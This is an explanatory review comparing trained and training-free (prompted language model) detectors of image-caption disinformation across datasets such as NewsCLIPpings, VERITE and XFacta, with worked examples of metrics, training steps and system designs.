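# Trained and training-free disinformation detectors on datasets they have not seen

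## What disinformation detectors do and how they are tested

Disinformation detection means automatically judging whether online content misleads the people who see it. Much current research concerns posts that pair an image with a caption, and detectors for these posts take both as input. Many researchers reserve the word disinformation for falsehoods spread on purpose and call unintended ones misinformation. Intent is hard to determine from a post, and *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak et al., 2024), a large survey of false claims online, does not record it. Detectors also assess posts without assessing the motive behind them.

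That survey also explains the interest in images. Human raters annotated claims from 135,838 English-language fact-checks, some from the 1990s. Among the most recent claims, about 80% involved an image, a video or audio. The most common way to mislead with an image was also the simplest, which was to make a false claim about what a picture, often an unaltered one, shows. AI-generated pictures were rare until the spring of 2023 and then multiplied, but simpler methods were still the majority when data collection ended that November. The figures are now three years old and cover only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, so they are a weak guide to what circulates today.

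### The task and the kinds of falsehood

*XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as deciding whether a post, consisting of one or more images and a text claim, is real or fake. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a music festival's grounds covered in rubbish. The caption dates the scene to June 2022, after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg. The photograph is genuine, but it dates from 2015.

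*MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three sources of falsehood in posts that combine text and images. The text may be false while the image makes it more believable, as when a convincing image accompanies the claim that a COVID-19 vaccine causes brain damage. The image may be false while the text is true. Liu and colleagues produced one such case by taking a caption about boats on the Thames and generating a picture in which the Queen's face appears in the river. Or the text and image may each be accurate but mislead in combination, typically through an out-of-context image, which is a genuine photograph paired with a caption about a different event, place or time.

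Papers define these categories differently, so the same term can cover different posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues label the festival post "miscaptioned" because its caption makes a false statement about the picture, and they reserve "out-of-context" for a true caption beside a genuine photograph of something else. Xiao and colleagues allow several labels per post and apply "out-of-context" whether or not the text is true. Each kind of falsehood also calls for a different check: comparing a claim with the facts, looking for traces of editing, or finding out where a photograph came from. According to Liu and colleagues, most detectors assume that every post contains a single, known kind of falsehood, and each of the thirteen earlier datasets they compare covers only one kind.

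Most systems return only "true" or "false", while fact-checkers often use finer scales. The fact-checking site Snopes uses more than ten ratings, which *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) condensed to five. Its main test keeps "unproven" as a third answer and excludes 218 posts that Snopes had rated as mixtures or as outdated. Researchers who reduce a finer scale to two classes have to choose where to divide it. *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, counted statements rated "half-true" as real and those rated "barely-true" as fake.

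### Trained detectors and training-free verification

A trained detector is a model with parameters fitted to posts labelled true or false. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) describes the usual construction. One pretrained network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and a small classifier learns from labelled posts which combinations go with which label. Some developers train only the classifier, as Sharma and Patil did, and others adjust the whole network. Given the festival post, such a detector has only the photograph and the caption, and neither shows the year. Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking...*, therefore added evidence retrieval, which collects related web pages and images. Their system runs a reverse search on the image to find text that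 has appeared with it, and searches with the caption to find other pictures of the supposed event. A trained network then uses this material to estimate the probability that the image and caption do not belong together.

Training-free verification means prompting an existing language model to check the post, without fitting any parameters to labelled examples of the task. Prompting with instructions alone is called zero-shot, and adding a handful of solved examples makes it few-shot. *E-FreeM2* (Phan, Pham and colleagues, 2025) is a training-free system built around two multimodal models, which are large language models that accept images as well as text. It searches the web with both the caption and the photograph. It then drops weak matches, non-English pages and sources outside a set of reputable outlets, and ranks what remains by visual similarity to the original. Google's Gemini checks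 whether the caption agrees with this evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini combines the result with its own analysis of the image to reach a verdict. For the festival post, a useful search result would be a page from 2015 with the same photograph.

"Training-free" detectors omit only the step of fitting a model to labelled true and false posts. Gemini and GPT-4o mini still went through very large training runs, and the filters that Phan and colleagues use to compare pictures and sentences are pretrained networks too. Developers may also use labelled posts in a smaller way, to choose a prompt or set a threshold. Dell'Oglio and colleagues, for example, tried three prompt templates on validation data before testing their language models.

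Papers also draw the line between trained and training-free detectors in different places. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, groups together all methods that leave a vision-language model's parameters frozen, including those that add a small classifier on top. These hybrids are still trained detectors, because the classifier that gives the verdict is trained on labelled posts. Web search does not separate the two kinds either, since trained detectors can use it and a language model can work without it.

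### Four datasets

*NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) is the largest of the commonly used tests for out-of-context images. It uses photographs and captions published by the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. To falsify a pair, a program kept the caption and replaced the photograph with one from another story published at least 30 days before or after. It chose a photograph that matched the caption, had a similar caption of its own, showed the same person in another setting, or showed a similar scene. The full collection holds about 988,000 unique pairs, but most studies use a balanced subset with 71,072 pairs for training, 7,024 for validation and 7,264 for testing.

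Every caption in the collection appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so exactly half the pairs are false and the caption alone does not show whether a pair is false. Luo and colleagues also filtered the pairs so that CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a sentence match, picks the true photograph over the false one half the time. The drawback is that no human propagandist made any of these pairs.

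*VERITE* is much smaller and closer to real cases. Papadopoulos and colleagues took 260 articles from Snopes and 78 from Reuters, and from each they extracted a photograph, its true caption and the false caption that had circulated with it. That gave 338 true pairs and 338 miscaptioned ones. They then made 324 out-of-context pairs themselves by searching Google Images for a similar but unrelated picture to set beside the true caption, which brought the total to 1,000. For example, one photograph shows a railway bridge that collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020. The false caption moved the event to the war in Ukraine in 2022, and the unrelated picture shows a collapsed bridge in Chile. The researchers also rewrote captions to remove words such as "allegedly", which a detector could use to predict the label.

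*DGM4* tests whether detectors can recognize machine manipulation. In *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, Shao, Wu and Liu (2023) selected stories about people from the same four news outlets as *NewsCLIPpings*. Software replaced the main face with someone else's or changed its expression, for instance from a smile to anger. To alter the text, it replaced the caption with another that names the same person, or reversed the sentiment of individual words. The dataset has 230,000 image-text pairs, of which 77,426 are unaltered and 152,574 are manipulated. In 32,693 of the manipulated pairs, both the image and the text are altered.

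Xiao and colleagues' dataset, XFacta, contains 2,400 posts from the platform X, half of them false, dated January 2024 to April 2025. BBC-certified journalists or X's Community Notes had flagged the false posts, and a person reviewed each entry. The true posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. The researchers collected about five times as many true posts as they needed and kept a selection that matched the false posts in topic and in the look of the images. They chose dates after October 2023, the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o, the main model in their tests, so that it would not have seen the events in training. They acknowledge that this protection weakens as newer models appear.

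### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of posts that a detector classifies correctly. On a balanced test such as XFacta, chance is 50%, because guessing at random and always answering "false" both score about that. On an unbalanced test, always answering "false" can score higher. It scores 66% on *DGM4*, and the same on *VERITE* if both kinds of misleading pair are put into one class. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoid this by scoring true pairs against each kind of misleading pair separately, or by asking for all three classes, where a random guess is right a third of the time.

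F1 looks at one class at a time. Suppose a test holds 100 false and 100 true posts, and a detector flags 80 posts as false, 60 of them correctly. Its precision on the false class, the share of flags that are right, is 0.75. Its recall, the share of false posts that it finds, is 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

The same calculation gives 0.73 for the true class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.70, so failure on a small class lowers it as much as failure on a large one. The program that always answers "false" on *DGM4* has an F1 of 0.80 on the false class and zero on the true class, so its macro-F1 is 0.40. Studies differ in their main measure. Dell'Oglio and colleagues report F1, Xiao and colleagues report accuracy overall and for each class, and Sharma and Patil lead with precision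 averaged over the classes, because wrongly flagging a credible post can be harmful.

None of these figures applies directly to a live platform, where false posts are a minority. If a detector correctly classifies 90% of true posts and 90% of false ones, then 90% of the posts it flags on a balanced test are false. On a platform where only 1% of posts are false, fewer than 10% of the posts it flags would be false.

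### Test designs

In an in-domain test, developers train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on a held-back part. The training and test posts then share their sources, period, format and labelling rules. Researchers call this shared set of characteristics a domain. In a cross-dataset test, developers train on one dataset and test on another. Sharma and Patil ran both tests on 225 combinations of components. They trained each combination on each of three datasets, tested it on the held-back fifth of the same dataset, and then ran it unchanged on the test portions of the other two. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, developers train on every available dataset except one and test on the one left out. This is closer to the situation of a developer who has plenty of old data and faces something new.

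Domain shift is any difference between the data used to build a detector and the data used to test it. Most studies treat each dataset as one domain, but Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that topic, type of text, source, period and labelling policy all change at once between datasets. For example, some of their datasets count satire as real, while others restrict "real" to factual reporting. Their experiments can show how much a detector's performance drops on a new dataset, but not which of these changes caused the drop.

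Tests also differ in how new the "unseen" dataset is to the detector. *CORE* (2026), a study of manipulation detection, trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. When the fourth was *NewsCLIPpings*, the training data included *MMFakeBench*, for which Liu and colleagues had taken some mismatched pairs directly from *NewsCLIPpings*. The test dataset was therefore not entirely new to the detector.

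Training-free systems fit awkwardly into all three designs. A zero-shot system has no training dataset, and so no in-domain score to compare with its scores on other datasets. Dell'Oglio and colleagues run such models on each test set. A system then counts as stable if it scores similarly across datasets, even though some datasets are harder than others. The evidence a system receives also matters. Xu and colleagues use a closed-book test, in which the model has only the post, a test with a fixed set of evidence, and a test with open web search, where they filter the results so that they don't reveal the answer.

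Researchers take three views of how trained and training-free detectors compare. Phan and colleagues hold that training-free verification transfers better, because fixed training sets go out of date while a web search stays current. Others prefer trained detectors wherever labelled examples exist and developers can adapt the model to them, and the in-domain results of Dell’Oglio and colleagues support this view. A more sceptical view, which draws on the work of Xiao and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, is that the results mostly reflect the datasets, the available evidence and what the language model has already memorised.

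## The case for training-free verification

Trained detectors learn from posts that people have already collected, labelled and published, and by then the falsehoods in circulation have often changed. Phan and colleagues argue that fixed datasets "quickly become outdated" for this reason. In *Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that collecting good labels for new kinds of forgery is "often infeasible or severely delayed".

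Language models also become outdated, because their training data doesn't cover events after their knowledge cutoff. The case therefore depends on search as much as on avoiding training. In *DEFAME*, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024) list three problems with a model that answers from memory: it fails on recent claims, cannot point to sources, and is more likely to make things up. Their system looks up the facts and uses the model's knowledge mostly for common-sense reasoning.

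### Cost, security and the example of fact-checkers

Developers can retrain a detector to keep it current, but they have to pay for it each time. Lakara, Channing and colleagues (2025) accept in *MAD-Sherlock* that fine-tuning, which means further training a pretrained model on examples of the task, improves results, but they object that it is "costly and requires frequent updates". Phan and colleagues count 99 million trainable parameters in SNIFFER, a multimodal model fine-tuned to spot out-of-context images, and none in their own E-FreeM2.

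That comparison leaves out the time and money needed to check each post. E-FreeM2 takes 12.77 seconds per post, and Lakara and colleagues estimate that their system costs $0.24 per post. At that price, checking a million posts would cost $240,000. The saving is much clearer for a newsroom that checks a modest number of claims than for a platform that wants to screen everything.

Attackers can also poison a labelled dataset by planting misleading examples, so that the detector learns the wrong pattern. A system with no task training has no such dataset to attack. However, an attacker can still publish pages for its searches to find, and Lakara and colleagues concede that their system cannot tell whether a retrieved article is true. Phan and colleagues reduce this risk by accepting evidence only from reputable sites. In their abstract, they also describe E-FreeM2 as robust against various attacks,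 but they report no experiment that tests this.

The last argument is that training-free systems can work the way professional fact-checkers do. Fact-checkers examine a picture and then look outside it for its source, date and earlier uses. Braun and colleagues modelled DEFAME on this routine. A multimodal language model plans which searches to run, runs them, summarises the results, reasons about the claim, chooses a verdict and writes a justification. If the evidence is insufficient for a verdict, the system returns to planning, for up to three rounds in total. Braun and colleagues contrast this with trained systems that "rely on superficial pattern matching".

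This argument supports using evidence, but trained detectors can use evidence too. A language model's advantage is that it can read any page of ordinary prose without first learning from labelled examples how evidence bears on a claim.

A language model can also explain its verdict. Lakara and colleagues asked journalists, academics and other people to judge ten image-text pairs each, then showed them their system's explanations and let them revise their answers. Average accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.7%. The system alone scored 80.0%. No group saw the verdicts without the explanations, so it is hard to tell whether participants learned from the system's reasoning or adopted its verdicts.

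### E-FreeM2 step by step

Phan and colleagues built E-FreeM2 to detect out-of-context images. For example, VERITE pairs a photograph of a collapsed bridge near Murmansk with a false caption about the war in Ukraine. Phan and colleagues did not test this pair, but E-FreeM2 would handle it roughly as follows.

E-FreeM2 first runs two searches. A text search with the caption collects article snippets, picture captions and page details. Here it would mostly return reports about bridges in wartime Ukraine. A reverse image search collects similar pictures with their captions, websites and publication dates, and it might return a 2020 report that used the same photograph.

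The system then measures how similar each result is to the post. A small language model turns the caption and each piece of text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a vision model does the same for the pictures. Cosine similarity compares two vectors and approaches 1 as their directions align. E-FreeM2 keeps only results that score at least 0.7. A copy of the bridge photograph would score close to 1, while a picture of another collapsed bridge might or might not pass.

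Further filters remove pages from sites outside a trusted set, pages in languages other than English, and duplicates, which the system recognises by website and title. The language filter could be a problem in this example, because it would discard Russian local news, the natural place to look for a bridge near Murmansk. The system would then have to rely on a trusted English-language outlet having published the photograph.

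E-FreeM2 ranks the remaining results by visual similarity and uses text similarity only for borderline cases. Phan and colleagues reason that similar pictures tend to keep their real context, whereas text is easier to manipulate. In the example, this ranking puts the 2020 report above articles that match the false caption better but show different bridges.

Two models then judge the post. Gemini receives the caption and the ranked results, and checks whether people, places, dates and events agree. It should detect that the same picture appears with another country and an earlier year. GPT-4o mini receives Gemini's finding and the photograph, looks for visible clues such as locations and objects, and gives a verdict with a confidence score from 0 to 10. If the filters had removed every useful page, GPT-4o mini would have had little basis for rejecting the post, because a collapsed bridge fits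 a caption about a war.

### Results on NewsCLIPpings

E-FreeM2, which uses no labelled training pairs, correctly classified 90.0% of the 7,264 test pairs in NewsCLIPpings. It caught 90.67% of the false pairs and accepted 89.49% of the true ones. Phan and colleagues list the trained detector SNIFFER at 88.4% in their results table and 88.8% in their text, so E-FreeM2 leads it by either 1.6 or 1.2 points. The trained network of Abdelnabi and colleagues scored 84.7%. Some other trained detectors do better than SNIFFER on this test.

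Phan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Accuracy fell to 76.48% without image evidence, to 77.05% without text evidence, and to 56.46%, not far above chance, without the trusted-site filter. Lakara and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the larger relative of GPT-4o mini, scored 70.7% on this dataset without search. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that unfiltered evidence can be worse than none.

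Part of the filter's effect may come from the dataset. All the photographs and captions in NewsCLIPpings come from four large news outlets. Phan and colleagues do not name the sites they trust, but a set of reputable English-language news outlets would probably include these four. A search limited to such sites has a good chance of finding the article in which the photograph first appeared, with its true caption. Many pictures on social media did not first appear in such an article.

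Phan and colleagues refer to experiments on two fact-checking benchmarks in their abstract, but they report experiments only on NewsCLIPpings. Those experiments show that a system can do very well on one dataset without labels, but not that its accuracy holds when the topic, the source or the kind of falsehood changes, which is the advantage training-free verification is supposed to have.

### Systems with scores on several datasets

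Other researchers who have tested training-free systems more widely include Braun and colleagues; Lakara and colleagues; Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ZoFia*; and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MRAFnd*. Each of the four systems has the same name as the paper that introduced it.

| System | Underlying model | Accuracy on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MAD-Sherlock | GPT-4o | NewsCLIPpings 90.8%, VERITE 85.2%, MMFakeBench 83.8% |
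| DEFAME | GPT-4o | VERITE 83.9%, AVeriTeC 70.5%, ClaimReview2024+ 69.7%, MOCHEG 59.2% |
| ZoFia | DeepSeek-V3 | PolitiFact 91.5%, GossipCop 79.0% |
| MRAFnd | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Weibo-21 86.3%, Weibo 84.8%, GossipCop 73.6% |

The gap between a system's scores on its best and worst datasets ranges from 7 points for MAD-Sherlock to almost 25 for DEFAME. Not all of this variation comes from the change of domain, because DEFAME also has a different number of answers to choose from on different datasets. It has two on VERITE (true and false), three on MOCHEG, and four on AVeriTeC and ClaimReview2024+. Still, none of the four systems performs equally well on every dataset.

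**MAD-Sherlock** uses a debate among several copies of a model. Each copy receives the same post, with summaries of up to three web pages found by reverse image search, and answers on its own. The copies then criticise one another's answers until they agree or three rounds have passed. Lakara and colleagues compared debate formats using LLaVA, an open multimodal model. The best format scored 86.2% on NewsCLIPpings with the web pages and 77.1% without them.

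Search mattered far less with GPT-4o. Debate scored 90.2% without web pages, and adding them raised the score by only 0.6 points. A single copy of GPT-4o with the pages scored 86.0%. Search may have mattered less because many of these news stories were in GPT-4o's training data. Either way, the result fits poorly with the idea that such systems succeed because they work from evidence.

MAD-Sherlock's score on VERITE is also less impressive than it looks, because about two thirds of the pairs there are misleading and the system tends to label pairs as misleading. Its reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged more than a third of VERITE's true pairs, compared with about one in six on NewsCLIPpings. When Lakara and colleagues tested the true pairs with each kind of misleading pair separately, accuracy was 79.5% for out-of-context pairs and 80.7% for miscaptioned ones. So on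 roughly balanced tests, the system's accuracy is ten or eleven points lower on VERITE than on NewsCLIPpings.

**ZoFia** handles text only and puts most of its effort into choosing what to search for. It picks out names in a news story and gives each a score:

salience = similarity(name, nearby sentences) × similarity(nearby sentences, whole story)

A name scores high only if it matters to its own passage and the passage matters to the story. The system searches for pages that mention all the selected names and adds short Wikipedia summaries. Copies of the model then examine the story's writing, plausibility and individual claims. Two of them argue for and against the story, and another decides. To keep the answers out of the search results, Wu and colleagues allowed only pages published before each story and blocked Snopes and the sites that had supplied the labels.

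ZoFia also uses surface features of the kind that critics of trained detectors distrust. One copy of the model looks for superlatives, emotional language and clickbait. On GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, removing this step lowered F1 from 61.2 to 58.9, and removing all search lowered it to 58.3. F1 was much higher on PolitiFact, which covers US politics, at 87.9. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to celebrity stories being subjective, ambiguous and hard to verify. If they are right, search helps less on topics where there is little good evidence to find.

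**MRAFnd** compares each new post with the five most similar posts in an unlabelled collection instead of searching the web. Zhang and colleagues observed that disinformation campaigns reuse old tactics, such as a misleading caption about the size of a crowd. A model reads the five posts in order and notes recurring patterns, then does the same in reverse order so that the first posts do not dominate. Two more copies of the model each judge the new post from one set of notes, and if they disagree, another copy decides.

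The system beat the same model working alone by about five to seven points on each dataset. Zhang and colleagues do not describe what the collection contains. If its posts came from the same datasets as the test posts, the system had access to unlabeled data from the test domain. Its retrieval is also fragile: when they replaced 30% of the retrieved posts with random ones, macro-F1 fell by about four to five points on average, while removing retrieval altogether lowered it by 3.3 points on Weibo.

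### A comparison on an unfamiliar dataset

None of these scores shows how a trained detector would have performed on the same unfamiliar data. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Multimodal Misinformation Detection using Large Vision-Language Models*. They gave LLaVA claims with related evidence and asked whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They tested it on Factify, which covers news from India and the United States. They compared LLaVA with a detector trained on MOCHEG, a collection of claims from Snopes and PolitiFact, and with another trained on Factify itself.

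With the evidence that came with the dataset, LLaVA reached an F1 of 0.595, the MOCHEG detector 0.456 and the Factify detector 0.870. As advocates of training-free verification would predict, their approach beat a detector from another domain, though it lost heavily to one trained on the right domain. But the MOCHEG detector was already weak. It scored only 0.491 on its own dataset, where LLaVA scored 0.534, so its score fell only slightly on the new one. LLaVA also did worse, at 0.521, when it used evidence from the researchers' own retrieval step. The models are two years old, so these figures are more useful for comparing the approaches than for judging what current systems can do.

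### The AVerImaTeC shared task

A more recent test was a contest that supplied labelled data and let teams choose whether to train on it. For *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,297 image-text claims from fact-checking articles. Systems had to choose one of four verdicts for each claim and supply evidence for it. A verdict counted only if it was correct and a language model judged that the evidence covered enough of what human annotators had found.

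The data illustrates the ageing problem. The 793 training claims end in May 2023, while the 352 test claims run to March 2025. Fact-checkers had refuted 95.3% of the training claims but only 78.1% of the test claims, so a detector that learned the old proportions would have started with a bias toward refuting claims.

Six teams reached the test phase, and all used a multimodal language model to give the verdict. The winning team, HUMANE, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 54.6%, against 11.4% for the organisers' baseline. It also used a better tool to extract text from the supplied web pages, which gave it 24.4% more material about the claims' text and probably helped its score. The system in *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) came second with 53.7%. It gives Gemini 3 Pro the results of every kind of search for every claim, because a model that chooses its own tools may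 choose badly.

A much simpler system took third place with 34.7%. In *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, Ullrich and Drchal (2026) combined a text search with a reverse image search and made a single call to GPT-5.1 for each claim. The call cost $0.013 on average, about a twentieth of the estimate for MAD-Sherlock, though search and page extraction cost extra. Both this system and HUMANE put solved examples from the training data into their prompts, so they used labels without fitting any parameters to them.

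*REVEAL* (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) describes a system built on a smaller open model that scored 23.6%. The system looks for refutations by adding words such as "hoax" and "fact check" to its searches, which sometimes made it too quick to reject claims. For example, it rejected the claim that a Finnish boulder had balanced on the rock below it for 11,000 years because it found a page that gave the figure as 11,500.

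Upravitelev and colleagues also tested whether training would help. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the training claims and ran it in the same system as the original version. On the 152 development claims, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.1% but lowered the contest score, which also requires good evidence, from 36.7% to 33.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, without fine-tuning, reached 90.1% and 44.7%. The result favours prompting a strong model over training a small one on a few hundred imbalanced examples, but the test did not cover a larger, better balanced training set. Fact-checkers had also refuted 92.8% of the development claims, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have had higher accuracy than Gemini 3 Pro.

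## The case for trained detectors

Upravitelev and colleagues had only a few hundred claims for fine-tuning, and the classes were imbalanced. Training works much better with more, better-balanced data, as in NewsCLIPpings. The best detectors trained on its pairs score about as high on its test set as the best training-free systems.

### How a trained detector learns

The simplest design for image-and-text posts builds on CLIP, which turns a picture and a sentence into similar vectors when they match. In the version that Abdelnabi and colleagues used, each vector has 512 numbers. They combined the image vector and the caption vector by multiplication and passed the result to a classifier. A basic classifier multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum z into the probability p that the pair is false:

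z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first weights are random, so the first probabilities mean nothing. Training compares each probability with the label y, which is 1 for a false pair and 0 for a true one. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −y log(p) − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

For a false pair, the loss is 0.11 if the detector assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label "false" and 2.30 if it assigns 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

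A single training step shows how the weights change. Suppose the classifier has one input, which measures how badly the picture and caption fit, and x = 0.8 for a false pair. With w = 0.5 and b = −1, the sum z is −0.6 and p is 0.35, so the classifier wrongly favours "true" and the loss is 1.04. The slope of the loss is (p − y) × x = −0.52 for the weight and p − y = −0.65 for the constant. Training moves each parameter a small distance against its slope. With a step size of 0.5, w rises to 0.76 and b to −0.68. For the same pair, p rises to 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.73.

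Real training uses much smaller steps and many pairs at once. In *RED-DOT*, for example, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) used 512 pairs per step and a step size of 0.0001. They made up to 100 passes through the training data, stopping early if ten passes brought no improvement. The arithmetic is the same for any input that correlates with the label, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

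CLIP with a classifier does poorly on NewsCLIPpings. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured 66.1%, and *HybridNet*, by Tah, Singh and colleagues, lists 68.7%. Low scores are unsurprising because Luo and colleagues filtered the pairs to make CLIP's own matching score useless. Papadopoulos and colleagues, the team behind VERITE, got much better results from CLIP by giving the classifier the image and caption vectors together with their sum, difference and product. The difference emphasises where image and caption diverge, and the product emphasises what they share. With a larger version of CLIP, this design reached 81.7% from the post alone, compared with 65.7% for an earlier detector using the same version.

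### Adding evidence from the web

CCN, a search-based network by Abdelnabi and colleagues, compares the caption with the text it finds, the photograph with the pictures it finds, and the photograph with the caption. Because many search results are irrelevant, CCN uses attention, which scores how well each result matches the post and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then averages the results using these weights, so the closest matches count most. A final classifier combines the three comparisons. CCN learns the parameters for both the match scores and the classifier from labelled pairs.

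CCN's 84.7% is almost 19 points higher than CLIP alone scored in the same study. A search for a true pair may return the article the pair came from, so a network could learn to answer "true" whenever an exact copy turns up. To prevent this, Abdelnabi and colleagues deleted exact copies from the same website for all true pairs, in training and testing. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3%, and later improvements to the network made up the loss. Eight crowd workers who received the same kind of evidence for 100 pairs averaged 81.0%, and the best reached 89%. CCN scored 80% on those pairs.

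Papadopoulos and colleagues objected that earlier detectors treated every search result as relevant. Their system, RED-DOT, ranks the results by similarity to the post and keeps only the top text and the top picture. One version is also trained to recognise irrelevant evidence. It receives each training post with the post's own evidence and, as decoys, the search results for a very similar post. The network predicts both the verdict and which items belong to the post, and its loss is the sum of the errors on the two tasks.

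RED-DOT's highest in-domain score, 90.3%, came from the version without decoys, while the version with decoys scored 87.9%. On the true and out-of-context pairs of VERITE, the version with decoys did better, scoring 76.9% against 70.6%. Choosing the version with the higher in-domain score would therefore have meant choosing the one that did worse on real cases.

Patel, Verma and colleagues (2025) designed *FRAUD-Net* to handle posts for which a search finds little or nothing. The detector also receives information about a post's subject, such as politics or health care, so that it can adjust during testing. To limit the effect of noisy training examples, Patel and colleagues analyse how consistent the detector's predictions are. Tah and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *FRAUD-Net*, list it at 91.1%.

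### Fine-tuning a multimodal model

SNIFFER is a version of InstructBLIP, a multimodal language model, tuned in two stages. The first taught the model to connect what a picture shows with the people, places and organisations in the news. The second trained it on GPT-4's explanations of why particular pairs were or were not misleading. SNIFFER can therefore explain its verdict in words, which CCN and RED-DOT cannot do. It scores 88.4%, less than the plain version of RED-DOT, which trains a small network on top of an unchanged CLIP. Tah and colleagues object that SNIFFER's approach is slow and needs written explanations as training data, which are much harder to obtain than true-or-false labels.

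| System | Design | Accuracy on NewsCLIPpings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a classifier | Trained, post only | 68.7% |
| CCN | Trained, with web evidence | 84.7% |
| SNIFFER | Fine-tuned multimodal model | 88.4% |
| E-FreeM2 | Training-free | 90.0% |
| RED-DOT, plain version | Trained, with web evidence | 90.3% |
| MAD-Sherlock | Training-free | 90.8% |
| FraudNet | Trained, with web evidence | 91.1% |

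Phan and colleagues report that E-FreeM2 outperforms SNIFFER, but RED-DOT and FraudNet both did slightly better than E-FreeM2. Of the 7,264 test pairs, RED-DOT classified about 22 more correctly than E-FreeM2, which could easily be chance, and FraudNet about 80 more. The systems also used different evidence, since RED-DOT relied on search results that Abdelnabi and colleagues had collected, while the training-free systems ran their own searches. Overall, the two approaches seem level on this dataset. The trained detectors used much smaller models but needed tens of thousands of labelled pairs from the same source as the test.

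### Small trained models against prompted language models

Several recent studies compare the approaches more directly by giving the same texts to small trained models and to prompted language models. They cover only text, and most test a step in fact-checking other than the final verdict.

One such step is to decide whether a statement is worth checking. For example, "The COVID-19 vaccine alters your DNA" is worth checking, but "I feel much better after getting vaccinated" is not. In *MultiCW*, Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) assembled 123,722 texts in 16 languages, half of them check-worthy. Two fine-tuned multilingual models, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, reached about 92% accuracy. The researchers also prompted 15 language models without solved examples. The best, Nemotron-4 with 340 billion parameters, reached 79%, and the next best reached 75% to 76%.

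Part of that gap may come from how the researchers built the dataset. Among the formally written texts, the check-worthy ones come largely from fact-checking articles, and the others are sentences from Wikipedia. A trained model could score well by telling the two styles apart, and both models were right on about 97% of these texts. For informal posts, 11 of the 16 languages initially lacked examples that were not check-worthy, so the researchers machine-translated some from English. In those languages, too, the label partly matches where the text came from. Prompted models had no chance to learn such patterns.

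Hyben and colleagues also tested their trained models on Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch, which were absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy fell to 87% for mDeBERTa and 81% for XLM-R. The loss is modest, but they built the new test the same way as the old one, with a similar mix of topics. They report no scores for language models on these languages, so the two approaches cannot be compared on them.

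For the second comparison, in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 900 Reddit comments about three claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, including the claim that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach. Models had to sort the comments into those that spread the claim, those that correct it, and the rest. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on 720 comments at a time, reached a macro-F1 of 0.62. The best of seven prompted models, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50. The gap was widest for comments that spread the claim, where RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.52 and Haiku 0.34.

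Training probably helped here because it conveyed the labelling rules. In the bleach example, annotators also counted ridicule and political jokes as spreading the claim. A prompt that offers only the label "spreads misinformation" gives no hint of that convention. When Lee and colleagues replaced the general labels with more specific ones for each topic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came much closer to RoBERTa:

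| Topic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, general labels | Claude Sonnet 4.6, specific labels | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Health | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Immigration | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The researchers derived the specific labels from the annotated comments, so this improvement also depended on labelled data. All three claims appeared in both the training and test data, so the study does not show how RoBERTa would handle comments about a different claim.

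### Verdicts in many languages

X-Fact tests more directly whether claims are true. It contains 31,189 claims in 25 languages, each with up to five pieces of evidence, and uses seven verdicts from "true" to "false", including "complicated". *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 57.7% for a fine-tuned XLM-R, which has 270 million parameters. It compares this with 16.9% for the best large model, Qwen 2.5, but that model had also been fine-tuned. The best score from prompting alone was 14.8%, from Mistral Nemo with one solved example for each verdict.

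Random guessing among seven verdicts would give a macro-F1 of up to about 14%, so the prompted models were barely doing the task. Fine-tuning the large models hardly helped. These results suggest a problem with these models or their setup more than a general weakness of prompting. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

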